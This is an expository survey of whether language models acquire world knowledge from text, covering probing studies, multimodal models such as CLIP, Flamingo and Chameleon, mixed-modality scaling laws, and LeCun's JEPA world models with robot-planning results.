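Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went, the octopus might get away with "Cool idea, great job!", but only because A reads meaning into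 the words. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks for help. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

The argument's final step is a prediction, and chatbots have since given sensible advice about bears. The octopus had heard only two people's conversations, while language models are trained on camping guides, accident reports and physics lessons. So the example shows only that a learner fails when its text doesn't cover a subject, a narrower conclusion than Bender and Koller wanted. They could reply, as they did about the catapult, that the frightened reader supplies all the meaning, and on their definition that may be right. But general AI, as defined by the tasks it can do, must give useful advice whether or not it means anything by it.

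Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its data include more than form, such as programs together with tests of what they should do. Web text contains a good deal of such data. A more basic objection is that facts about the world affect which words people write and in what order, so form may carry enough information to reconstruct much of the world's structure. Researchers have tested this by choosing something that text describes only indirectly and checking whether a network trained on that text represents it.

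### Colour, a board and a map

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how three language models trained only on text represent 18 common colour words with how people see the colours. They measured human perception using CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. They represented each word in a model by averaging the model's internal numbers for it over many sentences, such as "the skirt is red". They then checked whether words with similar representations named similar-looking colours.

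The relationships between colours in BERT, a 2018 model from Google, loosely matched those in human vision. In both, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and black. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, BERT reached 0.26 with sentences sampled from the web, and shuffling the colours removed the correlation. Larger models generally matched better. However, a much simpler method based on which words occur near each other reached 0.23, so most of this information can evidently be recovered from text without much understanding.

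In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They could check the state of this small world exactly. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "C5, D6", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

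Li and colleagues then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when the first network was untrained. They also altered the activity so that the probe read a disc as the other colour. The first network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so it was using this information.

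Simple linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same network and found that linear probes work if they are trained to detect "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that they also represent the board. The result has held up well, but Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a sentence about a kitchen leaves out almost everything in the kitchen.

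In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT studied Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and fitted a linear function to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model, the function accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in location across the world, but less than half within New York City. A similar function accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in historical figures' dates of death.

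Psychologists showed in 2009 that word statistics reveal roughly where American cities are, because people tend to mention neighbouring cities together. Llama 2 represents locations much more precisely. But finding this information with a probe doesn't show that the model can use it, for example to plan a journey.

### Reading as preparation for seeing

If text supplies usable knowledge of the visual world, training a model on text should make it easier to train the model to interpret images. The most direct test is *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), in which Han, Tong and colleagues trained more than 100 language models at Meta on text alone. They connected each model to a separate network that turns images into numbers, trained the combination on about three million images with captions or questions, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Because the image training was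 the same, differences in the scores came from the text used to train the language models.

More text generally led to better scores, but the kind of text mattered too. The researchers varied the share of text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, and the share that describes what things look like. Adding reasoning text helped until it made up about three quarters of the total, while the benefit of visual description soon levelled off. The best mixture for images had about 60 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent visual description.

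They then trained two models of seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with the mixture that had worked best for language and the other with more code and mathematics. The second averaged 38.64 per cent on the image tests, against 37.32 for the first, and did slightly better on language as well. The difference is small and comes from a single pair of runs.

Han and colleagues found that training on more reasoning text improved models' reasoning about pictures, whichever image network they attached. Recognizing objects and reading charts depended more on the image network and on training with pictures. The improvement in reasoning is good evidence for transfer from text to vision, but the models reached these scores only after seeing millions of images. The experiments also used still pictures, so they do not show whether training on text helps a model predict motion.

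### Correct answers from an incoherent map

In the taxi study mentioned earlier, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) occasionally replaced a turn that the model proposed with another legal one. When they did this at 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds. The map they reconstructed from the model's directions contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

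That model had seen only the shortest routes, which never show how to recover from a wrong turn. Models trained on random routes through the same streets handled detours far better. The Othello results fit this. When the network had trained on championship games, the probe was wrong about at least 9.4 per cent of squares, although the championship set was also much smaller than the random one. The failures may therefore come from narrow data as much as from next-token prediction. Web text is broad, but it consists mostly of what people found worth writing down. In August 2026 蒋 still reported Melanie Mitchell's complaint that language models often make mistakes when users upload a map and ask about it.

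In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions coded as tokens, and it predicted the paths accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formula that best fit the network's outputs was different and meaningless, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned many local rules for continuing a curve.

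Unlike the orbit network, which was not trained on physics books, chatbots can state Newton's law. The researchers therefore also gave three large language models, including OpenAI's o3, some of the forces as examples and asked for the rest. The models' answers did not follow Newton's law either. Text seems to teach models to state a law more reliably than to apply it unprompted.

In *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. The models agreed closely with people on ratings that had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They agreed less on ratings of sight, smell or touch, and least on which part of the body people use to act on the thing a word names. Models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision. The smell of a flower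 or the feel of a petal is hard to learn from text, at least as these ratings measure it.

All four models are now old. Repeating the study on current flagship models would be useful, but it would not show what a model can learn from text alone, because those models were also trained on images. Testing that would require a large new model trained without images, which few developers have a commercial reason to build.

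### Whether thought requires senses

None of these experiments shows whether a system without senses could think. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that it could. He considers a "pure thinker", a being with no senses that can reason about mathematics, logic and its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it lacks thought or understanding. Chalmers grants that some thoughts may need senses, such as knowing what red looks like, and that adding senses could make a system more capable. He does not argue here that today's models think.

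By contrast, a group of neuroscientists and engineers who met in 2025 hypothesize in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026). Their main reason is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This shows that bodies can lead to intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that a body is necessary, because every agreed example is also an animal and until recently nobody had built a capable system without a body. The group also suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, which they distinguish from actual general intelligence, but they give no test for telling the two apart.

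## 2021 onwards: adding images, sound and video to language models

A model trained only on text cannot take a photograph as input. Han and colleagues added image input by attaching a separate image network to each of their text models, an arrangement known as late fusion. In early fusion, one network processes text and images together from its first layer. Developers usually train early-fusion models on both text and images from the start, which makes them native multimodal models. Late-fusion models can also be native, and Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained some from scratch in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*.

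Suppose a photograph shows two glasses on a table, one near the middle and one on the left that is half over the edge. The question is "Which glass is likely to fall?"

### Late fusion: CLIP and Flamingo

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For every combination in a batch, the training program computed s(i, j), the similarity between image i and text j. For each image, it then minimized

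−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

and it did the same for each text. This quantity is small when an image is much more similar to its own text than to the other 32,767.

CLIP does not produce text, so it can't answer the question about the glasses directly. Instead, a user writes possible answers, such as "the glass on the left is about to fall", and CLIP scores how well each one fits the photograph. This works well for naming things. Given only the names of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, CLIP chose the right one 76.2 per cent of the time, about as often as a well-known network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled examples.

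CLIP is less reliable at identifying which glass is where. During training, few of the other texts in a batch mention a glass, so the networks can usually find the right text without working out the arrangement. Winoground, a 2022 test, uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". CLIP did worse than random guessing on two of the test's three measures.

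DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) could write an answer. DeepMind took its language model Chinchilla and an image network that it had trained in much the same way as CLIP. It froze both, so that further training could not change them, and trained new layers to connect them. The image network converts the photograph of the glasses into a grid of numbers, and a small additional network condenses the grid into 64 image tokens. As Chinchilla processes the question, the new layers add information from those tokens:

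new state = old state + tanh(g) × information from the image

The number g starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so the image has no effect at first and Flamingo behaves exactly like Chinchilla. Training then adjusts g to give the image as much influence as helps predict the next word. The trained model can write phrases that refer to the image, such as "the one on the left".

Flamingo beat the best specialised systems on six of 16 image and video tests when given 32 examples in its prompt. In DeepMind's experiments with a smaller version, replacing the pretrained language model with an untrained one and training everything together lowered the average score by about 13 points. Training the pretrained model further, instead of leaving it unchanged, lowered the score by 8 points, probably because the new data overwrote some of what the model had learned from text.

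If Flamingo gives the right answer about the glasses, the image network probably supplied their positions and Chinchilla probably supplied the fact that unsupported objects fall, but nobody can confirm this from the answer alone. In *Visual General Intelligence*, a collection of views on whether vision could lead to general AI, Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026) say it remains difficult to separate the contribution of visual experience from that of the language model in Flamingo and its successors.

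### Early fusion: Chameleon, Gemini and GPT-4o

Meta's Chameleon (2024) represents pictures as tokens, as language models do with text. A tokenizer that Meta trained beforehand divides a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 patches and replaces each with the closest of 8,192 codes. Chameleon receives the photograph of the glasses as 1,024 codes, followed by a few tokens for the question. A single transformer, which Meta trained from scratch on text and images, predicts the answer one token at a time. Because its vocabulary includes the image codes, the transformer can also produce another 1,024 codes, which a decoder turns into a picture of the broken glass.

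The codes lose detail. Meta reported that the tokenizer reconstructed text-heavy pictures poorly, so Chameleon would have trouble with a label on one of the glasses. Training was also unstable because text and images competed by driving the network's internal numbers ever higher, so Meta had to modify the network.

Google and OpenAI also describe something like early fusion in their best-known commercial models. Google said in December 2023 that it had pretrained Gemini on several modalities from the start. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and sound. In OpenAI's earlier voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-4 wrote a reply and a third model read it aloud, so GPT-4 never received the user's tone of voice. If someone shows GPT-4o the two glasses and asks the question aloud, the same network receives the picture and the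 alarm in the speaker's voice.

Neither company has published enough to show what happens to the photograph inside the model. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* that frontier systems are increasingly natively multimodal but developers keep the training details as trade secrets.

Commercial models generally accept more modalities than they produce. At the end of 2025, Google's documentation listed text, images, sound, video and PDF files as inputs to Gemini 3 Pro, and only text as output. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models accepted text and images and produced text. Google and OpenAI sold other models that generated images, speech and video. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, whose parameters anyone can download, accepted text, images, sound and video and produced text and speech.

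### Gato and PaLM-E: whether tasks help each other

For Gato (2022), DeepMind converted captions, conversations, game screens, button presses and robot joint angles into tokens, and trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks. For most of the games and robot tasks, the network imitated recordings of expert programs, each trained on one task by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 tasks. Unlike DQN, Gato used the same parameters for all its Atari games, and also for captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

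DeepMind's Gato showed that one network can hold many skills, but not that the skills help each other. It succeeded about 50 per cent of the time at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes, compared with 49 per cent for a system trained for that task. DeepMind also held four tasks out of training and measured how quickly versions of Gato learned them. Earlier training on the full mixture helped with some of these tasks, such as swinging up and balancing a simulated pole, but not with the Atari game Boxing, whose screen looks unlike most of the other data.

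Google's PaLM-E (2023) produced stronger evidence of transfer. It combined PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, with an image network of 22 billion, and Google trained it on robot planning along with questions about web images. PaLM-E wrote plans in words, such as "open the drawer", and separate controllers carried them out, whereas later robot controllers built on such models output the movements themselves. For one simulated planning task, Google used only 320 examples. Training on the full mixture more than doubled the success rate over training on that task alone. The mixture contained data from other robots as well as web images and text, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

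The training also damaged PaLM-E's language ability, especially in smaller versions. On tests of language generation, a version with 12 billion parameters lost 87 per cent of the performance of the language model it was built on, while the largest lost about 4 per cent.

### Competition and mutual help

Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI had already found, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), that different media follow similar scaling laws. They trained transformers on images, video, mathematics problems, and images with captions. In each case the loss fell smoothly towards a floor as compute increased. The best model size also grew at nearly the same rate for every medium, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.7. The Chinchilla paper later showed that this rate was too high for text. The 2020 results also give little evidence about what happens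 when one network is trained on very different kinds of data.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured this at Meta. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and molecules written as strings of symbols. For two kinds of data, i and j, in equal amounts, they proposed

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½ [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

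- L(N, Dᵢ) and L(N, Dⱼ) are the losses that separate models with N parameters would reach, each trained on one kind of data.
- C is the largest reduction in loss that training on both could bring, because each contains information about the other.
- A/N^α is the cost of sharing a network of limited size.
- B/D^β is the cost of having limited data, where D is the total number of tokens.

The joint model outperforms the two separate models if C is greater than the last two terms combined. Those terms shrink as the model and the data grow, so the formula predicts that modalities can go from competing to helping each other. PaLM-E fits this pattern, since it lost much less language ability at the larger size.

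From models of at most 6.7 billion parameters, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that a model trained on both speech and text would start to do better than separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest did better than the corresponding separate models. The prediction covered only this pair of modalities, and it concerned the average over speech and text, so the result doesn't show that speech made the model better at text.

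Khandelwal and colleagues measured each direction separately. They trained 268 models on text, images and sound, with between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. All were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks and use only a few of them for each token. In their formula, images multiply the useful amount of text by exp(v × h), where h is the share of images in the data and v, fitted at −0.558, measures how much images help or hurt. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, h is 1/11 and the factor is about 0.95, so adding the images harms text prediction as much as removing about 50 billion text tokens. Sound had no reliable effect on text.

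### How much data images need

The same studies disagree about whether images need more data than text. One way to compare them is by the exponent b in a formula where the best number of training tokens grows as the amount of computing raised to the power b. A larger b means a developer with more computing should use more of it for training on extra data and less for a bigger network.

| Study | Models trained | b for text | b for images | What the image loss measures |
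|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | More than 250 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Predicting image codes |
| Shukor and colleagues | 457 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Predicting the words of a caption from the image |
| Tong and colleagues | A range of sizes at each computing budget | 0.53 | 0.63 | Removing noise from image features |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 268 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Predicting image codes and caption words |

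The values for Aghajanyan and colleagues follow from the constants they fitted to text and to images alone.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found the largest difference between text and images. They trained models from scratch at Meta and New York University on text, video, captioned images and video with recorded actions. The models learned to predict text one token at a time and to remove random noise added to compressed versions of images. The scaling exponents imply that 100 times as much computing should be matched with about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much image data. They estimate that, relative to text, a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much image data as one with a billion. That is a long extrapolation, since most of their models used about 1.5 billion parameters for each token. Mixture-of-experts models narrowed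 the gap, with exponents of 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images.

The disagreement probably arises because the studies define image learning differently. Shukor and colleagues' models never produce images, so their image loss is calculated on words. Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict images, but as codes that have already lost detail. Tong and colleagues' description of vision as "data-hungry" refers to one way of training a model to generate images, and it might not hold for other uses of vision.

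Training repeatedly on the same images doesn't help much. In Khandelwal and colleagues' fitted formula, a second pass over the same images was worth 63 per cent of a pass over new ones, a third 23 per cent and a fifth 3 per cent. They contrast this with earlier work in which text kept nearly all its value over four passes, though they note that mixture-of-experts models may benefit less from repetition in general.

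Shukor and colleagues also tested whether starting from text helps, by comparing native models with copies of a language model already trained on more than two trillion text tokens. The native models caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on web pages containing pictures. Shukor and colleagues conclude that native training could require less computation overall, once the original text training is counted. That argument is weaker for a developer who already has a good language model or needs one anyway.

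In one study, early and late fusion performed about equally well when both started from scratch. After further training on questions about pictures, models of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 per cent with early fusion and 46.8 per cent with late fusion. Early fusion also used less memory and trained faster. Although these models were small, the results suggest that late fusion may remain popular mainly because it lets developers reuse networks they have already trained.

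### Whether images improve reasoning in text

So far, training language models on images and video has mostly expanded the kinds of input they can take and output they can produce. It has had little measured effect on their reasoning in text, and some of the effects are negative.

Much of the evidence comes from text prediction. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved prediction of web text but slightly worsened prediction of a separate collection of notes. Adding captioned images worsened both. They attribute this to the captions, which are unlike ordinary prose, rather than to the images. Captions might also explain part of the harm that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, since their image data was also captioned.

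The effect of training on images on a model's text performance also depends on the type of network. Tong and colleagues report the loss as perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between, so lower is better. At their largest computing budget, adding images to the training data improved an ordinary network's perplexity on web text from 13.6 to 13.3 but worsened a mixture-of-experts network's from 12.0 to 12.3.

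Adding images to a finished language model can cause larger losses. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text model on 50 billion tokens of mixed data. When text made up only a fifth of the mixture, the model's text loss rose sharply and did not settle. This did not happen when text made up four fifths.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better reasoning, and direct tests are rare. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) notes that few papers on new multimodal models test them on language alone. It varied the amounts of text and images used to train small models, with some text-only training throughout to prevent forgetting. The images neither harmed language ability nor consistently improved it, though there were only a few runs.

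Alibaba made a similar comparison at a larger scale for Qwen3-Omni in 2025. It trained models of about 30 billion parameters with and without images and sound, keeping the text training the same. The multimodal model did about as well as the text-only model on text tests of knowledge and mathematics. Alibaba reported that adding images or sound brought no measurable gain in language ability, while including text substantially improved performance on image and sound tasks.

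Two developers have reported gains on text-only tests after multimodal training. One of them, NVIDIA, reported that its NVLM model (2024) scored an average of 4.3 points higher on mathematics and coding, while some comparable open models lost several points. But NVIDIA had also added high-quality text and many mathematics problems to the training data, which alone could explain the improvement.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (2026) scored higher on two text exams after reinforcement learning on visual tasks. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 84.3 to 86.4 per cent, a gain of about four questions. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent. A useful next experiment would give another copy of the model the same amount of practice on text problems, to see whether the images mattered.

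Transfer from text to vision is easier to find. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of image data, the models consistently generated better images. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped their models describe images but interfered with generating them. The kind of pairing may also matter. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that several earlier studies lowered the share of images with matching text by adding more text, which also increased the total amount of data, so the effects of these two changes could not be separated.

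Video has helped most with tasks that involve seeing or moving. Tong and colleagues trained some models on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of those questions plus 80 billion tokens of another kind of data. Every mixture, including the one with unlabelled video, led to better results than the questions alone.

Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in navigation. A model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and learned to predict the next view. Given a picture of the goal, a planning program used these predictions to choose among 120 sequences of movements. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video gave better plans than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In a separate experiment, raising the share of navigation data above 1 per cent brought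 almost no further benefit. The researchers scored the plans against recorded routes and did not test them on a robot, so the result does not show how well the model would perform after a wrong turn.

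## 2022 onwards: predicting video in abstract form

Adding images to a language model still leaves text at the centre of its training. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks text should not be at the centre. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he wrote while at Meta, he asked how machines could learn, largely by observation, to represent the world, predict it and act in it. He proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latent representation of missing data rather than the data itself.

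### What a child sees

LeCun's stated goal is human-level intelligence, and he often compares machines with children. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that robots still cannot do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car is fully autonomous, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He concluded that language had turned out to be easy and the real world hard, much as Moravec had in 1988. Before the first driving lesson, the teenager has spent some sixteen years seeing and moving, and LeCun wants to give machines something equivalent to that experience.

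In his talks he estimates how much data they contain. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun allows each of them one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes at four bytes per token. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes. Reading that much text without a break would take a person some 200,000 years. LeCun infers that no system will reach human level from text alone.

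The number of bytes a learner receives does not measure how much it can learn from them. By LeCun's formula, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, which as text would fill more than 10,000 novels. Video is highly redundant, because each frame is nearly the same as the one before. LeCun replies that a network trained by prediction needs redundancy, since it can only predict one part of the data from another if the two are related. He is right about that, but comparing bytes is still misleading, because the view of a blank wall is very redundant and there is hardly anything to learn from it.

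People blind from birth are a harder case for him, because they receive none of these bytes yet learn to talk, reason and plan. In 2019 the psychologist Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults understand verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle" very similarly. This suggests that 10^14 bytes of vision are not what makes a person intelligent. It does not show that text is enough, since blind people still have touch, hearing and their own movements.

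### Why LeCun would not predict pixels

The other half of LeCun's case is about the form of the prediction. A language model can handle uncertainty by assigning a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. If a network must predict a single frame, and training penalizes every wrong pixel, its safest prediction is an average of the possible frames, which is blurry. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail".

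That claim may be too strong, because a video generator can avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random. It will then show a glass breaking in sharp detail, with plausible shards, though not the ones that would really result. The better argument is that a robot choosing a movement would use computing power to generate detail it does not need.

LeCun's argument is about what language models can achieve, not what they cost. Tech Brew (2025) reports that he predicted world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and that nobody in their right mind would then use today's type of language model. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that such models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

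### How a JEPA learns

The largest published test of the idea on robots is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. Suppose one of its training clips shows the glass falling from the table. Training on the clip goes as follows:

1. The training program cuts the clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels makes 2,048 patches. The program then hides some of them, such as those that show the glass near the floor.
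2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, their latent representation.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these lists and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts a list for each hidden patch.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden patches. Its lists for the hidden patches are the targets.
5. The program compares predictions with targets and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

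In symbols, training minimizes

‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m gives the hidden positions, E is the encoder, E′ is its second copy, P is the predictor, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences.

The JEPA only has to predict what the encoder keeps, which might be little more than the fact that there is a glass and it is moving down, whereas a pixel predictor would have to get every reflection on the glass right.

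This freedom creates a problem, because the encoder also helps to set its own targets. If it gives every patch of every video the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor can always predict zeros and have no error. Training then reaches the best possible score even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse. It can't happen when the targets are pixels or words, because the network can't change those.

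V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by restricting how the second copy can change. Training never adjusts that copy to reduce the error. Instead, its parameters slowly follow a running average of the encoder's, so the encoder cannot lower the error by immediately making the targets easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that such a procedure does not, in general, minimize any well-defined quantity, which makes it hard to say when it will work.

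Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more principled remedy, LeJEPA, in November 2025. They argue that the representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that spreads equally in every direction, because that shape minimizes the expected error on unknown later tasks. LeJEPA adds a penalty for departing from this shape. Checking the shape directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions, so the training program projects the points onto many random lines and tests whether the points on each line form a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projections onto all possible lines match the Gaussian's, the whole cloud has the right shape. A collapsed encoder puts every point in the same place, so every line shows a single spike and the penalty is large. With this penalty, they needed no second copy of the encoder. One of their larger networks reached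 79 per cent on ImageNet when they froze it and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

### From watching to planning

V-JEPA 2 cannot choose actions after pretraining on video alone, because the clips do not record any. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame's representation, the state of the gripper and an action, and predicts the next frame's representation. Each action consists of seven numbers that describe changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The recordings include failed attempts, and the researchers trained the predictor without labels for which attempts succeeded or what the operator was trying to do.

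To use this model, called V-JEPA 2-AC, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The planning program encodes the picture and searches for the action a that minimizes

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z represents the current frame, s is the state of the gripper and z_g represents the goal picture. The program samples 800 possible actions, predicts the result of each, keeps those that come closest to the goal, and samples another 800 around them. After ten rounds the robot carries out the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

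Looking again after each action matters because the model's predictions are only roughly right. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres to one side, but the model predicted that moving about 5 centimetres in that direction would come closest to the goal. A robot that looks again can cover the remaining distance with its next action.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot controller that imitates recorded actions.

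| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup more often than it grasped it, which shows that the success rates are rough. Still, on most of the tasks its advantage over Octo is too large to be luck. V-JEPA 2-AC used only about 23,000 robot recordings, while Octo learned from more than a million before further training on the collection those 23,000 came from. Training on video seems to have reduced the need for robot data, but the comparison doesn't establish this. V-JEPA 2-AC plans while Octo imitates, and planning alone may account for some of the gap. A cleaner test would use the same planner with an encoder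 that wasn't trained on the video.

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tested the video generator Cosmos, using the same kind of search to choose actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even with only a tenth as many candidates, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent of trials and the box in 50 per cent, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. In a separate grasping test, both succeeded with the box in only 20 per cent of trials. These results support LeCun's argument about the computation required, at least for robots that must plan by search. They are weaker support for his claim that predicting pixels fails, since Cosmos was not designed for this use and its slowness limited how many actions it could consider.

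### What a million hours of video bought

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, about sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It is still not well ahead of the child, which suggests that ability depends on more than hours of vision.

Its encoder is good at recognizing movement. A classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output identified the action 77.3 per cent of the time on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. The best image-only encoder in the comparison reached 55.4 per cent. On kitchen videos, the model's five best guesses about what the cook would do one second later included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for an earlier system built on a large language model.

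More video helped only a little, however. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million clips raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point. In a separate comparison, selecting YouTube scenes that resembled established research collections raised it by 1.4 points over using unselected YouTube video. Both results fit the objection that most footage adds little to what a model can learn from other footage. But selection may also have helped because three of those collections supply the material for the tests.

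### A smaller model and its mistakes

Maes and colleagues took the opposite approach to size. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It learns its encoder and its predictor together from recordings with actions, using LeJEPA's penalty to prevent collapse:

loss = ‖predicted next representation − actual next representation‖² + 0.1 × penalty

LeWorldModel's encoder reduces each frame to 192 numbers. Planning takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which relies on a frozen image encoder trained on about 124 million pictures. The tests were simulated tasks with one clear goal each. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at reaching with a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

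The model did worst against competing models on the easiest task, finding a way between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty forces the encoder to spread its representations over all 192 dimensions, while a position in two rooms takes only about two numbers to describe.

They also borrowed a test from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They measured surprise as the gap between the predicted and the actual representation. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, which matters more to a robot that pushes blocks than a change of colour does. The rise for colour changes was much smaller and not statistically significant.

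But the encoder can drop too much. When the researchers trained another network to turn the predicted representations of the cube task back into pictures, the overall scene came out well but details such as the gripper's angle did not. Unlike the reflections on a glass, that angle may be something a robot needs to pick an object up. The JEPA design does not guarantee that the details that are easy to predict are the ones that matter for the task.

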